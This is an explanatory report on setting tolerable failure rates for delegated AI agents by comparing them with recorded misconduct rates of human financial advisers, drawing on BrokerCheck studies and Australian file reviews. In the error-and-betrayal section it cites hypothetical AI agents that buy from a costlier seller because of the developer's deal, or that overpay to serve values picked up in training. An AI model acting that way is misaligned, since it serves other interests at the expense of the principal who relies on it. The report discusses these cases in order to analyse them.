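# Using human agents' misconduct rates to set tolerable failure rates for AI agents

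## What it means to judge an AI agent by the human record

Financial advisers, stockbrokers and estate agents make decisions about other people's money and property, and some of them make mistakes or steal. Companies have begun to offer AI systems for some of this work. Anyone who licenses, deploys or hires such a system has to decide what failure rate to tolerate, and the record of the people who already do the job is an obvious source for that number.

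A woman of 60 has $400,000 in a retirement fund and does not want to manage it herself. She authorises a human adviser to choose investments, place trades and shift the money into safer assets as she nears retirement. Now suppose that she gives an AI system the same authority over the same account. In both cases she is the principal, the person on whose behalf an agent acts. The AI system is a delegated AI agent because it takes decisions or actions for her, whereas a chatbot would only answer her questions. Sellers use the word "agent" more loosely, and Quick, Colter and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Next Wave Arrives*, a market survey for the research centre FinRegLab, that it sometimes refers to systems that give financial advice but cannot act on it.

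Hardly anyone asks what failure rate would be acceptable for the human adviser. The client checks that he has a licence, perhaps talks to a friend who uses him, and accepts whatever risk comes with the profession. With the AI agent, somebody has to write down a tolerable rate, which is the highest failure rate at which the person responsible would still judge it acceptable to delegate to the agent.

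### Agents, conflicts and duties

Any such arrangement faces the principal-agent problem, in which one person gives authority to another whose incentives or goals differ from hers. Without safeguards, the agent may betray the principal for its own benefit (Erickson 2026, *Who Does Your AI Work For?*). The principal cannot watch everything the agent does, and she often lacks the expertise to judge what she sees. Riedl and Desai (2025) give a simple example in *AI Agents and the Law*. A buyer sends an agent to get 100 widgets for $10,000. The agent finds them for $9,000, bills her $10,000 and keeps the difference. Because the buyer gets her widgets at the price she expected, she cannot tell from the result that she has lost $1,000.

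A conflict of interest tempts an agent in this way. The *Staff Bulletin* (2022), from the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, defines a conflict as any interest that might incline a broker or adviser, "consciously or unconsciously", to give advice that is not disinterested. Examples include commissions, sales quotas, fees that rise with the size of the account, and a firm's wish to sell its own products. The staff think every broker and adviser has at least some conflicts. Counting conflicts is therefore a poor way to count failures, because an agent fails only when a conflict biases its advice.

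How far it may bend depends on the legal standard. A suitability standard asks whether a recommendation fits the customer. FINRA's *Suitability*, a guide from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, divides the duty into three:

- The broker must have reason to believe that the product suits at least some investors.
- The broker must have reason to believe that it suits this customer, given her age, finances, goals and tolerance for risk.
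- A broker who controls the account must not trade so often that the whole series of trades is excessive, even if each trade would pass alone.

A recommendation triggers the rule. Between recommendations it asks little.

A fiduciary duty is wider and covers the entire relationship between adviser and client. Under the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), it has two parts. The duty of care requires advice in the client's best interest, a reasonable investigation of what the adviser recommends, and monitoring that fits the agreed service. The duty of loyalty forbids the adviser to put its own interest ahead of the client's and requires it to remove each conflict or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. The client cannot waive the duty as a whole, and disclosure alone does not satisfy it, because the advice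 must still be in the client's best interest.

Suppose two funds both fit the 60-year-old's needs, but one charges 0.2% a year and the other 1.2%, with part of the higher charge going to whoever sells it. On $400,000, the difference is $4,000 a year. Under a bare suitability standard, a broker may recommend either fund. A fiduciary may recommend the more expensive one only if he reasonably concludes that its other advantages outweigh the cost, and he must be open about the payment he receives. He also may not choose the cheaper fund on cost alone. The same sale can therefore be a failure under the fiduciary standard but not under suitability. In the United States, Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019, has replaced the suitability rule for brokers' recommendations to retail customers and moved brokers' duties closer to an adviser's.

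Who offers an AI agent determines which of these duties applies to it. Automated advisers (robo-advisers) registered with the SEC owe their clients the same fiduciary duty as any other registered adviser. Erickson observes that a general conversational assistant currently owes its users no such duty, even when they ask it about money.

### Error and betrayal

The two halves of fiduciary duty, care and loyalty, correspond to two kinds of failure, error and betrayal. An error is a failure of care or skill that serves no one's interest at the principal's expense. In a betrayal, the agent is disloyal: it deceives the principal or serves itself, its firm or another party at her expense. Erickson makes the same distinction, allowing a fiduciary honest mistakes but not self-dealing at the client's expense.

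In a case of clear error, the woman tells her adviser that she has retired, and he forgets to update her file. Her money stays in volatile shares for another year, and she has to sell some of them at a loss to pay her bills. His fee is the same either way, so he gains nothing from the mistake.

A mutual fund often sells the same portfolio in several share classes with different fees. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *SEC Division of Examinations issues risk alert to investment advisers on conflicts* (2026), SEC examiners found that some advisers had not told clients that cheaper classes of the same funds were available. An adviser who knows this, stays silent and collects the extra revenue clearly betrays the client, who gets nothing for the extra money she pays.

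Billing mistakes are a less clean example of error, because an overcharge benefits the firm whether or not anyone intended it. They are also not rare. An SEC staff alert quoted in Reg Compliance Watch's *SEC exam risk alert* said that examinations had often led advisers to return money after fee billing and calculation errors. One check is the direction of the mistakes. Honest slips should undercharge clients about as often as they overcharge them, so a firm whose slips nearly all run in its own favour deserves a closer look. An examiner who searches only for money owed to clients will miss the undercharges needed for this comparison.

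The hardest case is the adviser who believes in the costly fund he sells. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2016), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, compared the personal portfolios of 3,276 advisers at two Canadian fund dealers with those of their 488,263 clients between 1999 and 2013. The advisers earned commissions on what they sold and owed clients a duty of suitability and fair dealing, but not a fiduciary duty. Their own funds charged an average of 2.43% a year, against 2.36% for their clients' funds, and both groups fell about 3% a year short of risk-adjusted benchmarks after costs. This suggests that commissions were not driving the bad advice, since the advisers would then probably have bought something better for themselves. Canadian financial firms gave financial support for the research, and the two dealers made up only about 5% of their sector, but salesmanship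 does not easily explain why the advisers kept chasing past returns and buying expensive funds after they left the industry.

This case is hard to classify as error or betrayal. The adviser deceives nobody, and his failure is one of skill. Yet he earns a commission on advice that costs his client money, and a business that pays by commission may well attract and keep people who sincerely believe in expensive products. American law does not always have to settle the question, because the SEC can bring some claims against an adviser by proving negligence alone, but someone counting failures does. The safest course is probably to record such cases separately and calculate the error and betrayal rates twice, with and without them. If the choice changes the verdict on an AI agent, readers of the verdict ought to know.

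AI agents produce both kinds of failure. Riedl and Desai call the first the errant tool problem, and one of their examples is a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43. They illustrate the second with an imagined user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty. The purchase is a betrayal whether or not the software "wanted" anything, because betrayal is defined by whose interest the purchase served. Quick and colleagues distinguish the same two risks in consumer finance. Developers might build a tool that steers people towards products that pay the developer more, or a tool might misread vague instructions and move into riskier investments than the customer asked for.

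Some cases here are also borderline. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, the agent pays more than it had to because the more expensive seller has promised to end animal cruelty, a cause that fits values the agent acquired in training. Nobody pockets the difference, but the principal has unknowingly paid for somebody else's priorities, which makes the case closer to betrayal than to a mistake.

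### What a base rate needs

A base rate is how often a kind of failure occurs in a stated population over a stated amount of activity. To calculate one, an investigator needs a definition of failure, a population of agents or clients, a unit of exposure (such as one adviser working for one year, or one task) and a way of finding the failures. Changing any of these changes the rate, and changing the unit of exposure does so even when everyone agrees about what happened.

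A hypothetical firm has 100 advisers, each with 80 clients, and each client's account has 20 transactions a year, for a total of 8,000 clients and 160,000 transactions. In one year, three advisers make careless mistakes that harm a total of 15 clients, each in one transaction. A fourth adviser puts 45 of his clients into needlessly expensive share classes that pay him more, with five transactions for each client.

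| One year at the invented firm | Per adviser | Per client | Per transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 3% | 0.19% | 0.009% |
| Betrayal | 1% | 0.56% | 0.14% |
| All failures | 4% | 0.75% | 0.15% |

The overall failure rate can correctly be given as 4%, 0.75% or 0.15%, depending on the unit counted. The unit also affects which kind of failure is more common. Error is three times as common as betrayal when counted per adviser, but betrayal is three times as common as error when counted per client, because one disloyal adviser betrayed more than half of his clients.

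A yearly failure rate likewise does not determine how many advisers ever fail. When four of the same 100 advisers fail each year, the share who have failed at least once after ten years is 4% if the same four fail every time, and 40% if four new ones fail each year.

If one AI agent replaced all 100 advisers and harmed the same 60 clients in the same 240 transactions, the failure rates per client and per transaction would stay the same, but the rate per adviser would rise from 4% to 100% because the only agent failed. The per-adviser rate would no longer be informative, which is a problem because official records of human misconduct usually count people. For example, the recorded misconduct rate for American financial advisers, about 0.60% a year, is a share of advisers, so it can't be compared directly with an AI agent's failures per task.

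How the firm finds failures also affects the measured rate, though less visibly. If the firm learns of a failure only when a client complains, and 20 of the 60 harmed clients complain, the measured rate per client is 0.25% while the true rate is still 0.75%. Betrayals are likely to be undercounted more than errors. The client whose shares fell at the wrong moment knows that something happened to her, but the client in the more expensive share class sees a fund that performs more or less as promised.

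### The yardstick argument

The case for judging an AI agent by the human record can be set out in four premises and a conclusion.

1. Regulators and clients allow human agents to act in a role, although they know that some fraction of those agents' work fails.
2. By allowing this, they accept that failure rate as tolerable for the role.
3. A failure rate that is tolerable in a human agent is tolerable in an AI agent that does the same job.
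4. This AI agent fails no more often than human agents do.
5. Regulators and clients should therefore allow it to act.

The first premise describes ordinary practice. As Erickson remarks, few people expect perfection even from a child's guardian, and no licensing system for advisers has required a failure rate of zero. The third premise is a demand for consistency, which gives the argument much of its appeal. If the woman with the retirement fund may hire an adviser from a profession with a known failure rate, a rule that bars her from using an AI agent with a lower rate seems to leave her worse off. The fourth is a matter of measurement, to be settled separately for each AI agent and each role.

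An AI agent's rates of error and betrayal need to be compared with the human rates separately. At the invented firm, the human rate per client is 0.19% for error and 0.56% for betrayal, or 0.75% together. An AI agent with 0.05% error and 0.65% betrayal would pass a test on the combined rate, with a total of 0.70%, even though it betrays clients more often than the humans did. A law that forgives honest mistakes but forbids self-dealing does not justify accepting more betrayal in exchange for fewer errors.

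Even when run twice, the argument rests on four assumptions.

The comparison is valid only if a failure by the AI agent is the same sort of event as a failure by a human agent, with losses of similar size and a similar spread across clients.

The measurements for human and AI agents must also use the same definition of misconduct and the same unit of exposure, and the two groups' clients and tasks must be equally difficult.

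Detection and redress must also match between the human and the AI agent. Redress is what the principal gets after being harmed, chiefly compensation or a reversal of the transaction. Two agents with the same failure rate expose the principal to different amounts of harm if most of one agent's failures are caught and repaired but few of the other's are. Human and software agents also face different deterrents. Riedl and Desai point out that a human agent who misbehaves can face financial and even criminal penalties, while a software agent cannot.

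Finally, the human standard has to be worth keeping, meaning that clients and regulators would choose the present misconduct rate and don't just accept it because they have so far been unable to reduce it.

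## Counting misconduct in the official records of brokers and advisers

The figure of 0.60% a year for American financial advisers comes from BrokerCheck, a free website run by FINRA where anyone can look up a broker's licences, past employers and disciplinary record. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, collected the entries for everyone who held a FINRA registration between 2005 and 2015, about 1.2 million people. They call them all financial advisers, although the group includes traders and investment bankers who never meet a private client and leaves out about 51,000 advisers who register only with the SEC.

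The recorded misconduct rate is the share of agents with a misconduct entry in an official register. In an average year, 0.60% of advisers received a new entry. Over their careers, 7.28% had received at least one.

### Six categories out of 23

FINRA sorts the entries, which it calls disclosures, into 23 categories. Many, such as personal bankruptcies and complaints that the firm rejected, have little to do with how an adviser treats clients. Egan and colleagues counted six categories as misconduct because the matters in them had ended badly for the adviser.

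| Category counted as misconduct | Advisers with a new entry in a year | Advisers with an entry on record |
|---|---|---|
| Customer dispute, settled | 0.317% | 3.71% |
| Left job after allegations | 0.183% | 0.98% |
| Final action by a regulator | 0.096% | 1.23% |
| Criminal case, concluded | 0.025% | 2.05% |
| Customer dispute, award or judgment | 0.017% | 0.57% |
| Civil case, concluded | 0.003% | 0.03% |
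| Any of the six | 0.603% | 7.28% |

The rows add up to more than the total because some advisers have entries in several categories. The 17 categories left out include complaints that customers withdrew, that firms denied or that were still pending. Each year, 0.311% of advisers had a new denied complaint, almost as many as had a new settlement. Counting all 23 categories would raise the annual rate to 1.62% and the career figure to 12.73%.

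Some of the six categories are weaker evidence of misconduct than they appear. FINRA's category for concluded criminal cases includes acquittals and dismissals. An adviser who resigns after an accusation gets a job-separation entry even if the accusation is never proven. Settlements, which make up about half of the annual rate, require a payment to the customer but no finding of fault.

Egan and colleagues calculated the annual rate by checking whether each adviser had a new entry in each year, which gave almost 8 million combinations of adviser and year. An adviser with five new entries in one year counts once. Each entry counts in the year somebody made the claim, which may be later than the misconduct. For the career figure, they checked whether the adviser had any entry up to that point. The average adviser in the data had 11 years' experience. If 0.60% of advisers offended each year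 and nobody offended twice, about 6.6% would have a record after 11 years, which is close to the career figure of 7.28%.

The match is partly luck. Many offenders offend twice, which should lower the career figure, but entries from before 2005 raise it. At 0.025% of advisers a year, criminal cases would take about 80 years to reach the 2.05% on record, so most of them probably date from before the study period, and some perhaps from before the adviser joined the industry. *Deleting misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2020), a study of how brokers clear their records, used the same six categories for 2007 to 2017. Among brokers who never asked for a deletion, about 5% had an entry from that period, and 9% had one when earlier years were included.

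The annual misconduct rate is a better comparison for an AI agent's rate than the share of people with misconduct at any point in their careers. That share depends on how long people stay in the job and how far back the register goes, and an AI agent has no comparable career because its developer may replace it within a year.

The annual rate also moved with the stock market. According to the trade publication ThinkAdvisor, it started near 0.5%, rose to almost 1% in 2008 and 2009, and then fell back to about 0.5%. Clients who lost money in the crash probably looked harder at their advisers and complained more often, which is a likelier explanation for the rise than a temporary doubling of dishonesty among advisers.

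FINRA counted 639,723 registered representatives in 2025. At a rate of 0.60% a year, about 3,800 of them would receive a new misconduct entry each year. But the rate doubled and halved within one decade and may well have changed again since 2015, so anyone setting a limit for an AI agent today should first recompute the rate from BrokerCheck.

### Error and betrayal in the register

The categories show how a case ended but little about what the adviser did. To learn more about the conduct itself, Egan and colleagues analysed the written descriptions, which were available for 92% of the misconduct cases. The last column of the table below sorts the allegations by this report's definitions of error and betrayal. The shares add up to more than 100% because one entry can contain several allegations.

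| Allegation | Share of misconduct entries | Error or betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable investment | 21.3% | Could be either |
| Misrepresentation | 17.7% | Betrayal if the adviser knew |
| Unauthorised activity | 15.0% | Betrayal if it served the adviser |
| Omission of key facts | 11.6% | Betrayal if the adviser knew |
| Fees or commissions | 8.7% | Could be either |
| Fraud | 7.9% | Betrayal |
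| Breach of fiduciary duty | 6.5% | Could be either |
| Negligence | 5.8% | Error |
| Risky investments | 3.7% | Could be either |
| Churning (excessive trading) | 2.6% | Betrayal |
| Other | 42.5% | Unknown |

Very few of these entries can be confidently classed as betrayal or error. Fraud and churning together appear in at most 10.5% of entries, and negligence in 5.8%. Multiplying those shares by the annual rate of 0.60% gives about 0.06% of advisers a year for clear betrayal and 0.03% for clear error. If every allegation of misrepresentation, omission and unauthorised activity were also a betrayal, the betrayal rate could be as high as 0.33%. These figures are rough, because the shares are of entries and the annual rate is of advisers, but they show how wide the uncertainty is.

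Egan and colleagues lean towards betrayal, arguing that settlements this large point to wrongdoing and fraud rather than clerical errors or ignorance. They also built two measures of "severe" misconduct, limited to allegations such as fraud, churning and unauthorised activity, and found that on these measures too, past offenders were much more likely to offend. This evidence makes bad luck an unlikely explanation, but it does not exclude incompetence. A careless mistake can cost a client a great deal, and an adviser who sincerely believes in a bad product, as the Canadian advisers studied by Linnainmaa and colleagues seem to have done, will sell it repeatedly.

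This is a serious gap for the yardstick argument, because the register supplies only a single rate that mixes error and betrayal.

### Repeat offenders and the firms that employ them

Almost 8% of the advisers registered in 2015 had a misconduct entry, and 27% of those had two or more. To work out how many repeat offenders chance alone would produce, Egan and colleagues noted that advisers stay in the data for an average of 3.6 years after their first entry. If every adviser ran the same risk of 0.6% a year, the share who offended again in that time would be:

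1 − (1 − 0.006)^3.6 = 2.14%

The actual share, 27%, is more than twelve times as large. The main text of the 2017 revision of the paper gives this figure beside the 2.14%, so it is the right figure to compare with it. For the same share, the revision's introduction gives about one quarter, and the abstract that Egan and colleagues published with the 2019 journal version gives "roughly one-third".

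An adviser with a past entry was 2.4 percentage points more likely than other advisers to receive a new one in any given year. Egan and colleagues describe this as five times the average risk. The risk faded slowly. Among offenders, 11% received another entry in the following year, about 4% in the fifth year and 1.5% in the ninth. The ninth-year rate was still more than double the average.

Part of this gap may arise because one bad product can bring complaints from several clients over several years, making a single episode look like repeated misconduct. That could inflate the figures for the first year or two, but is unlikely to affect the ninth. Advisers who see clients all day also have more opportunity to offend than colleagues in the back office. When Egan and colleagues compared only advisers at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year, the gap shrank from 2.4 points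 to 1.9. In a separate test that allowed for each adviser's quality rating, revenue and assets under management, it was 1.4 points, still more than half of the original gap.

If about 7% of advisers have a past misconduct entry, the 2.4-percentage-point gap implies that the yearly risk of misconduct is slightly over 0.4% for an adviser with a clean record and nearly 3% for one with a past entry. A client can use this difference when choosing an adviser. The average of 0.60% is the risk for a client who chooses without checking.

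Misconduct rates also differ widely between firms. Among firms with at least 1,000 advisers in 2015, Oppenheimer & Co. had the highest share of advisers with a misconduct record, 19.6%. At First Allied Securities and Wells Fargo Advisors Financial Network, more than one in seven advisers had a record, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. The type of business explains some of the spread. UBS's wealth management business, UBS Financial Services, had a rate of 15.1%, while its investment bank, UBS Securities, had a rate of 1.5%. But Egan and colleagues found that differences between firms persisted after they accounted for business model, partly because firms with many offenders are more willing to hire offenders.

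Advisers who had passed an investment adviser exam were about 50% more likely than the average adviser to receive a new misconduct entry, even though passing the exam makes them more likely to owe clients a fiduciary duty, which is a stricter legal standard. This does not show that the duty fails, because investment advisers often make decisions for their clients, which gives them more opportunity to do harm, and a client can bring a claim against a fiduciary for conduct that a suitability rule would allow.

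Misconduct was also more common where clients were likely to know less about finance. In counties below the median for both household income and college education, 1.07% of advisers a year received an entry between 2009 and 2013. That was 19% higher than the rate of 0.90% in counties above both medians.

Egan and colleagues found that misconduct rose with income when other factors were held constant, so it would be wrong to conclude that low income attracts misconduct. A county with 10% higher income had a misconduct rate about 0.06 percentage points higher. The rate was 0.19 points lower for every 10-point increase in the share of college graduates, and 0.34 points higher for every 10-point increase in the share of residents over 65. This would fit advisers who seek out clients with money and little financial training. Better detection by customers does not seem to explain the pattern, because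 education and age showed the same pattern in cases that firms or regulators started.

The right human base rate for an AI agent therefore depends on who its clients are. A company that sells an agent mainly to retired people should compare it with human advisers who serve retired people, whose recorded misconduct rate is probably above 0.60%.

### Doctors and public officials

Egan and colleagues also compared advisers with two other occupations. In 2010, when complaints about advisers were unusually common, 0.97% of advisers received a misconduct entry. That year there were about 1.2 malpractice cases per 100 doctors and fewer than 0.01 corruption cases per 100 public employees.

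The annual rates for doctors and advisers are similar, but malpractice claims are spread across a larger share of the profession. More than half of American doctors face a claim at some point, whereas misconduct is confined to about 8% of active advisers. Egan and colleagues infer that malpractice is "quite random" and adviser misconduct is not. Most malpractice is presumably error, while corruption is by definition betrayal, so a rate that combines error and betrayal can't properly be compared with the rate in either occupation.

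The comparison with public employees also overstates the gap between the two groups, because the officials' figure includes only corruption cases, while the advisers' figure includes settlements and resignations. The closest equivalent for advisers is the criminal category, at 0.025% a year. That is still more than double the officials' rate, but the gap is much smaller than it is with the 0.60% figure.

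### Narrower and wider definitions

Qureshi and Sokobin (2015), in *Do Investors Have Valuable Information About Brokers?*, found a much lower rate using FINRA's registration database, the source of BrokerCheck's information. They counted a broker only if a customer's complaint led to an award or to a settlement above a threshold of $10,000 until May 2009 and $15,000 afterwards. They did not count regulators' actions, criminal cases or job separations. They called this measure "investor harm" and warned that it "does not imply malfeasance". Fewer than 1.5% of the 181,133 brokers in their sample met the definition at any time between 2000 and 2013.

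In *How Widespread and Predictable is Stock Broker Misconduct?*, McCann, Qin and Yan (2016) put the exact share at 1.3% and attributed the gap mainly to the choice of brokers. Qureshi and Sokobin included only brokers who first registered in 2000 or later and who held licences in more than three states for at least half of their time in the industry. FINRA staff treat the second condition as a sign that a broker deals with the public. In a summary on the website of their firm, SLCG Economic Consulting, McCann and colleagues say that this selection excluded 85% of all brokers, including those most likely to have engaged in misconduct. When they applied the same narrow definition of misconduct to every broker, it was much more widespread.

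The cut-off date alone would lower the 1.3% figure. The figure leaves out any broker with 30 years of complaints. It also gives a broker who registered in 2012 the same weight as one who registered in 2000, even though the later registrant had at most two years in which to harm a client.

| What counts | Whose records | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any disclosure | All advisers | One year | 1.62% |
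| The six misconduct categories | All advisers | One year | 0.60% |
| Customer settlements and awards | All advisers | One year | About 0.33% |
| Any disclosure | All advisers | Career | 12.73% |
| The six misconduct categories | All advisers | Career | 7.28% |
| Awards, and settlements above a threshold | Brokers registered since 2000 with licences in several states | Up to 14 years | 1.3% |

Both sides had an interest in how BrokerCheck was judged. Qureshi and Sokobin worked for FINRA, which runs the website, and their main conclusion was that it gives investors valuable information. McCann and colleagues belong to a firm that consults on securities litigation, and they called the site "worthless in its current hobbled form". In Qureshi and Sokobin's data, the 20% of brokers with the highest predicted risk accounted for more than 55% of the harm cases, which does support the finding that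 misconduct is concentrated.

The securities industry thought that even 7% was far too high. Carroll (2016), in *Flawed Report Overstates Advisor Misconduct*, set out the objections for SIFMA, the trade association of the advisers' employers, whose reputations were at stake. He wrote that about 60% of customer complaints end in a settlement, and that firms often settle to save time and money. After the 2008 crisis, many customers filed claims because the whole market had fallen. Others won awards over products that failed, such as Lehman structured notes, where the adviser may have done nothing wrong. Job separations could be based on "mere accusations" that had nothing to do with clients. He also wrote that fewer than half of the 640,000 people registered with FINRA were advisers who dealt with clients.

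Matvos replied in ThinkAdvisor that he and his co-authors had used only the categories "which we think are clear", and that their overall disclosure rate of 12.7% was very close to FINRA's own figure of 12.6%. The match confirms that they copied the register accurately, but not that a settlement means misconduct, which was the point in dispute.

Egan and colleagues found that each of the six categories, including settlements, predicted further misconduct. If settlements mostly reflected a falling market, they would not help much in predicting which advisers would be in trouble years later. Some advisers who settled were probably still blameless, but we can't tell from the register how many.

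Carroll's point about staff who do not deal with clients works against his own case. Traders and compliance officers have little chance to mistreat a client, so including them lowers the rate. If he is entirely right about settlements and none of them involved misconduct, the annual rate would drop from 0.60% to roughly 0.29%. But if all the remaining misconduct came from the half of the population that deals with clients, the rate among those people would be about 0.58%, close to the original figure. Both assumptions are extreme, but they suggest that correcting for his objections would not always lower the rate.

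### Entries that brokers have deleted

Brokers can ask an arbitrator to delete an allegation from the register, a process called expungement. For customer complaints, FINRA's rules at the time of Honigsberg and Jacob's study allowed this only if the claim was false, factually impossible or clearly erroneous, or if the broker was not involved in the alleged conduct. Brokers could not use this process to remove criminal, civil or regulatory entries.

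Honigsberg and Jacob found 6,660 requests to delete allegations from brokers' records between 2007 and 2016, equivalent to about 12% of the allegations that customers and firms made in that period. Arbitrators approved 84% of the requests that they decided on the merits. The brokers who obtained deletions were later 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct, which suggests that not all the deleted allegations were baseless.

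That comparison is not quite fair, because brokers who seek expungement have more experience and more contact with private clients than the average broker. To get closer to an experiment, Honigsberg and Jacob used the random lists of possible arbitrators that FINRA draws up for each case, some of which contain more lenient arbitrators than others. Among borderline cases, brokers who won a deletion later had an average of 0.31 more years with new allegations or deletions than brokers who lost. Much of the difference came from further deletions. A cleared record may itself encourage misconduct, since FINRA punishes repeat offenders more severely and a deleted offence no longer counts.

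Expungement has a fairly small effect on the base rate. Arbitrators deleted 4,575 allegations and about 53,500 remained, so restoring all the deleted ones would add less than 9%. If the same proportion held for the six misconduct categories, the annual rate would rise from 0.60% to about 0.65%. This is probably an overestimate, because some of the deleted allegations were false.

### Failures that nobody finds

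A much larger number of failures may never reach the register. Egan and colleagues acknowledge that they could count only misconduct that somebody detected and that ended in a settlement or a decision against the adviser. Estimating the rest requires knowing the detection share, the fraction of failures that anyone discovers. This is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the undiscovered failures.

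Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, found a way to address the problem for large companies. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of the large listed companies in the United States, collapsed after fraud at its client Enron was exposed in late 2001. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to search the old accounts carefully, and journalists, investors and short sellers were looking for similar frauds. Companies with other auditors faced less suspicion.

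The method rests on two assumptions. Before the collapse, Andersen's clients committed fraud as often as other companies did. After it, the extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud among them. If both hold, the rate of discovered fraud among former Andersen clients is the true rate for every company, and the detection share in normal conditions is:

detection share = rate of discovered fraud at other companies / rate of discovered fraud at former Andersen clients

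Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators find fraud at 2% of ordinary companies and at 6% of former Andersen clients. The true rate is then 6% for both groups, and investigators find a third of the cases under ordinary scrutiny.

Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, looking at misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The detection share was 0.29 for securities fraud that auditors exposed, 0.34 for restated accounts, 0.47 for securities fraud in general and 0.52 for cases that led to SEC accounting enforcement. Their best estimate, which combines the first two measures, is 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45). They use "fraud" loosely, since the companies nearly always settled before a court could decide whether anyone had intended to deceive.

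The evidence for the first assumption is good. On eight measures of fraud or fraud risk from 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies. Dyck and colleagues repeated the comparison on three of the misconduct measures for 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had passed, and found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

The second assumption is almost certainly too strong, because even the new auditors of Andersen's old clients must have missed some fraud. If they did, ordinary scrutiny catches less than a third of fraud, so 0.33 is an upper bound.

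The correction for undetected cases is a simple division:

true rate = recorded rate / detection share

For advisers, 0.60% divided by 0.33 gives 1.8% a year. The confidence interval alone gives a range from 1.3% to 2.5%.

This calculation shows how sensitive the base rate is to detection, but it does not give the true rate for advisers, because the detection share comes from large companies that misled their shareholders. An adviser's client receives her own statements and may notice a trade she never approved, but she has no auditor, and no journalist or short seller is watching her account. Dyck and colleagues found that, for securities fraud in general, the detection share fell from 0.47 at large companies to 0.29 at smaller ones, probably because a small company has less money to attract lawyers. A client who has lost $3,000 may also have trouble attracting a lawyer.

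The 0.60% is the share of advisers with at least one entry in a year, and an adviser who fails several clients has several chances of getting caught. If each failure independently has a one-in-three chance of discovery, an adviser with three failures has a 70% chance of at least one entry. Dividing the 0.60% by one-third would then overstate the number of bad advisers.

The division also assumes that every recorded entry is a real failure, which SIFMA disputed. If a quarter of the entries involved no failure, the true rate would be 0.60% × 0.75 / 0.33, or about 1.4%.

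A single detection share cannot be right for both error and betrayal if advisers hide their betrayals. If the recorded rate were 0.30% for each, and people discovered half of the errors but only a fifth of the betrayals, the true rates would be 0.6% for error and 1.5% for betrayal.

This affects the limit someone sets for an AI agent. Suppose reviewers check everything an agent does and find a failure rate of 1.5%, in the same units as the human figure. That is two and a half times the recorded rate of 0.60% for human advisers, but if the true human rate is 1.8%, the agent is safer than a human adviser.

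## Checking the advice itself with file reviews and test clients

Misconduct usually enters an official register after somebody notices a problem. File reviews and audit studies examine the advice itself, so they can also catch failures that no client notices. In a file review, a regulator or an outside expert reads an adviser's records and judges the advice against the adviser's legal duties. In an audit study, researchers train people to pose as clients, send them to real advisers and record what the advisers recommend. Both methods find far more failure than the 0.60% a year on the American register, and in one Australian review, 91% of the files failed.

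### Three reviews of Australian advice

Australians save for retirement through a compulsory system called superannuation, and most of the money is in large, closely supervised funds. A saver can instead set up a self-managed superannuation fund (SMSF), become its trustee and choose the investments, which may include property bought with borrowed money. The saver also takes on legal duties and running costs, so an SMSF doesn't suit everyone.

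The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial advisers, has checked several times whether advisers recommend these funds to the right people. Its reviewers apply the best interests duty and two related obligations. In practice, the best interests duty requires an adviser to ask about the client's circumstances, investigate products that might suit her (including the fund she already has) and base his judgements on what he learns. The related obligations require him to give her appropriate advice and to put her interests first if they conflict with his own or his firm's. The file failure rate is the share of reviewed files that do not show compliance with these duties.

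ASIC's *Review of SMSF establishment advice* (2025) covered 100 advice files from the year to April 2024, and 62 failed. In 27 of the 62, the reviewers had significant concerns that the advice would harm the client. These files usually had a combination of problems, such as risky investments, high running costs and a client who was not suited to being a trustee. In 24 of the 27, the adviser had also failed to put the client's interests ahead of their own, their firm's or an associate's.

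ASIC used misconduct reports, complaints data and other risk indicators to pick 12 firms and 27 of their advisers, so these figures are not a base rate. Peter Burgess, head of the SMSF Association, an industry body, said in Professional Planner's *ASIC's SMSF review highlights serious BID issues* (2025) that the files covered cases where a self-managed fund looked unsuitable on its face. His members have an interest in making that point, but ASIC agrees that the sample does not represent the sector.

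An earlier review, ASIC's *SMSFs* (2018), did use a random sample. The tax office supplied contact details for 2,370 self-managed funds set up in September 2016. ASIC's staff asked each fund's trustees or tax agent who had advised the trustees, then used legal powers to obtain the full files. An independent expert judged 250 of the files. As a check, ASIC's staff reviewed one in five of these, and their findings differed from the expert's in seven cases, all in minor ways. In 228 files, or 91%, the adviser had not shown that he complied. Given the sample size, the true rate for such advice was probably between 87% and 94%.

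The third review, ASIC's *Financial advice* (2018), looked at Australia's five largest banking and financial services institutions, which both give advice and sell their own products. Reviewers read 40 randomly selected files from each, all involving an adviser who had recommended the institution's own superannuation product to a new customer. The failure rate was 75%.

| | Random sample of self-managed funds | Random sample at five large institutions | Sample chosen for risk |
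|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the advice | Around September 2016 | February 2015 | May 2023 to April 2024 |
| Files reviewed | 250 | 200 | 100 |
| Failed | 91% | 75% | 62% |
| Did not show that the client came first | 86% | 75% | 51% |
| Serious concern about harm | 10% | 10% | 27% |

Oddly, the advisers ASIC chose because they seemed risky failed less often than the random sample. Advice may have improved between the two reviews, since Australia raised its education and ethics standards for advisers from 2019. The reviewers may also have become more lenient about paperwork. Concerns about harm were more common among the chosen advisers, at 27% against 10%, but the two reviews defined harm differently, so we can't safely read a trend from the table.

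### What it takes to fail

A file fails unless it shows that the adviser did his job. The reviewers in both 2018 studies worked only from the file, without interviewing the adviser or the client. If an adviser had compared three funds in his head and written none of it down, his file would fail even if he had picked the best one. ASIC's *SMSF advice needs significant improvement* (2018) reported from the random review that around 90% of the advice "did not comply with relevant laws", but the review shows only that 91% of the files did not demonstrate compliance.

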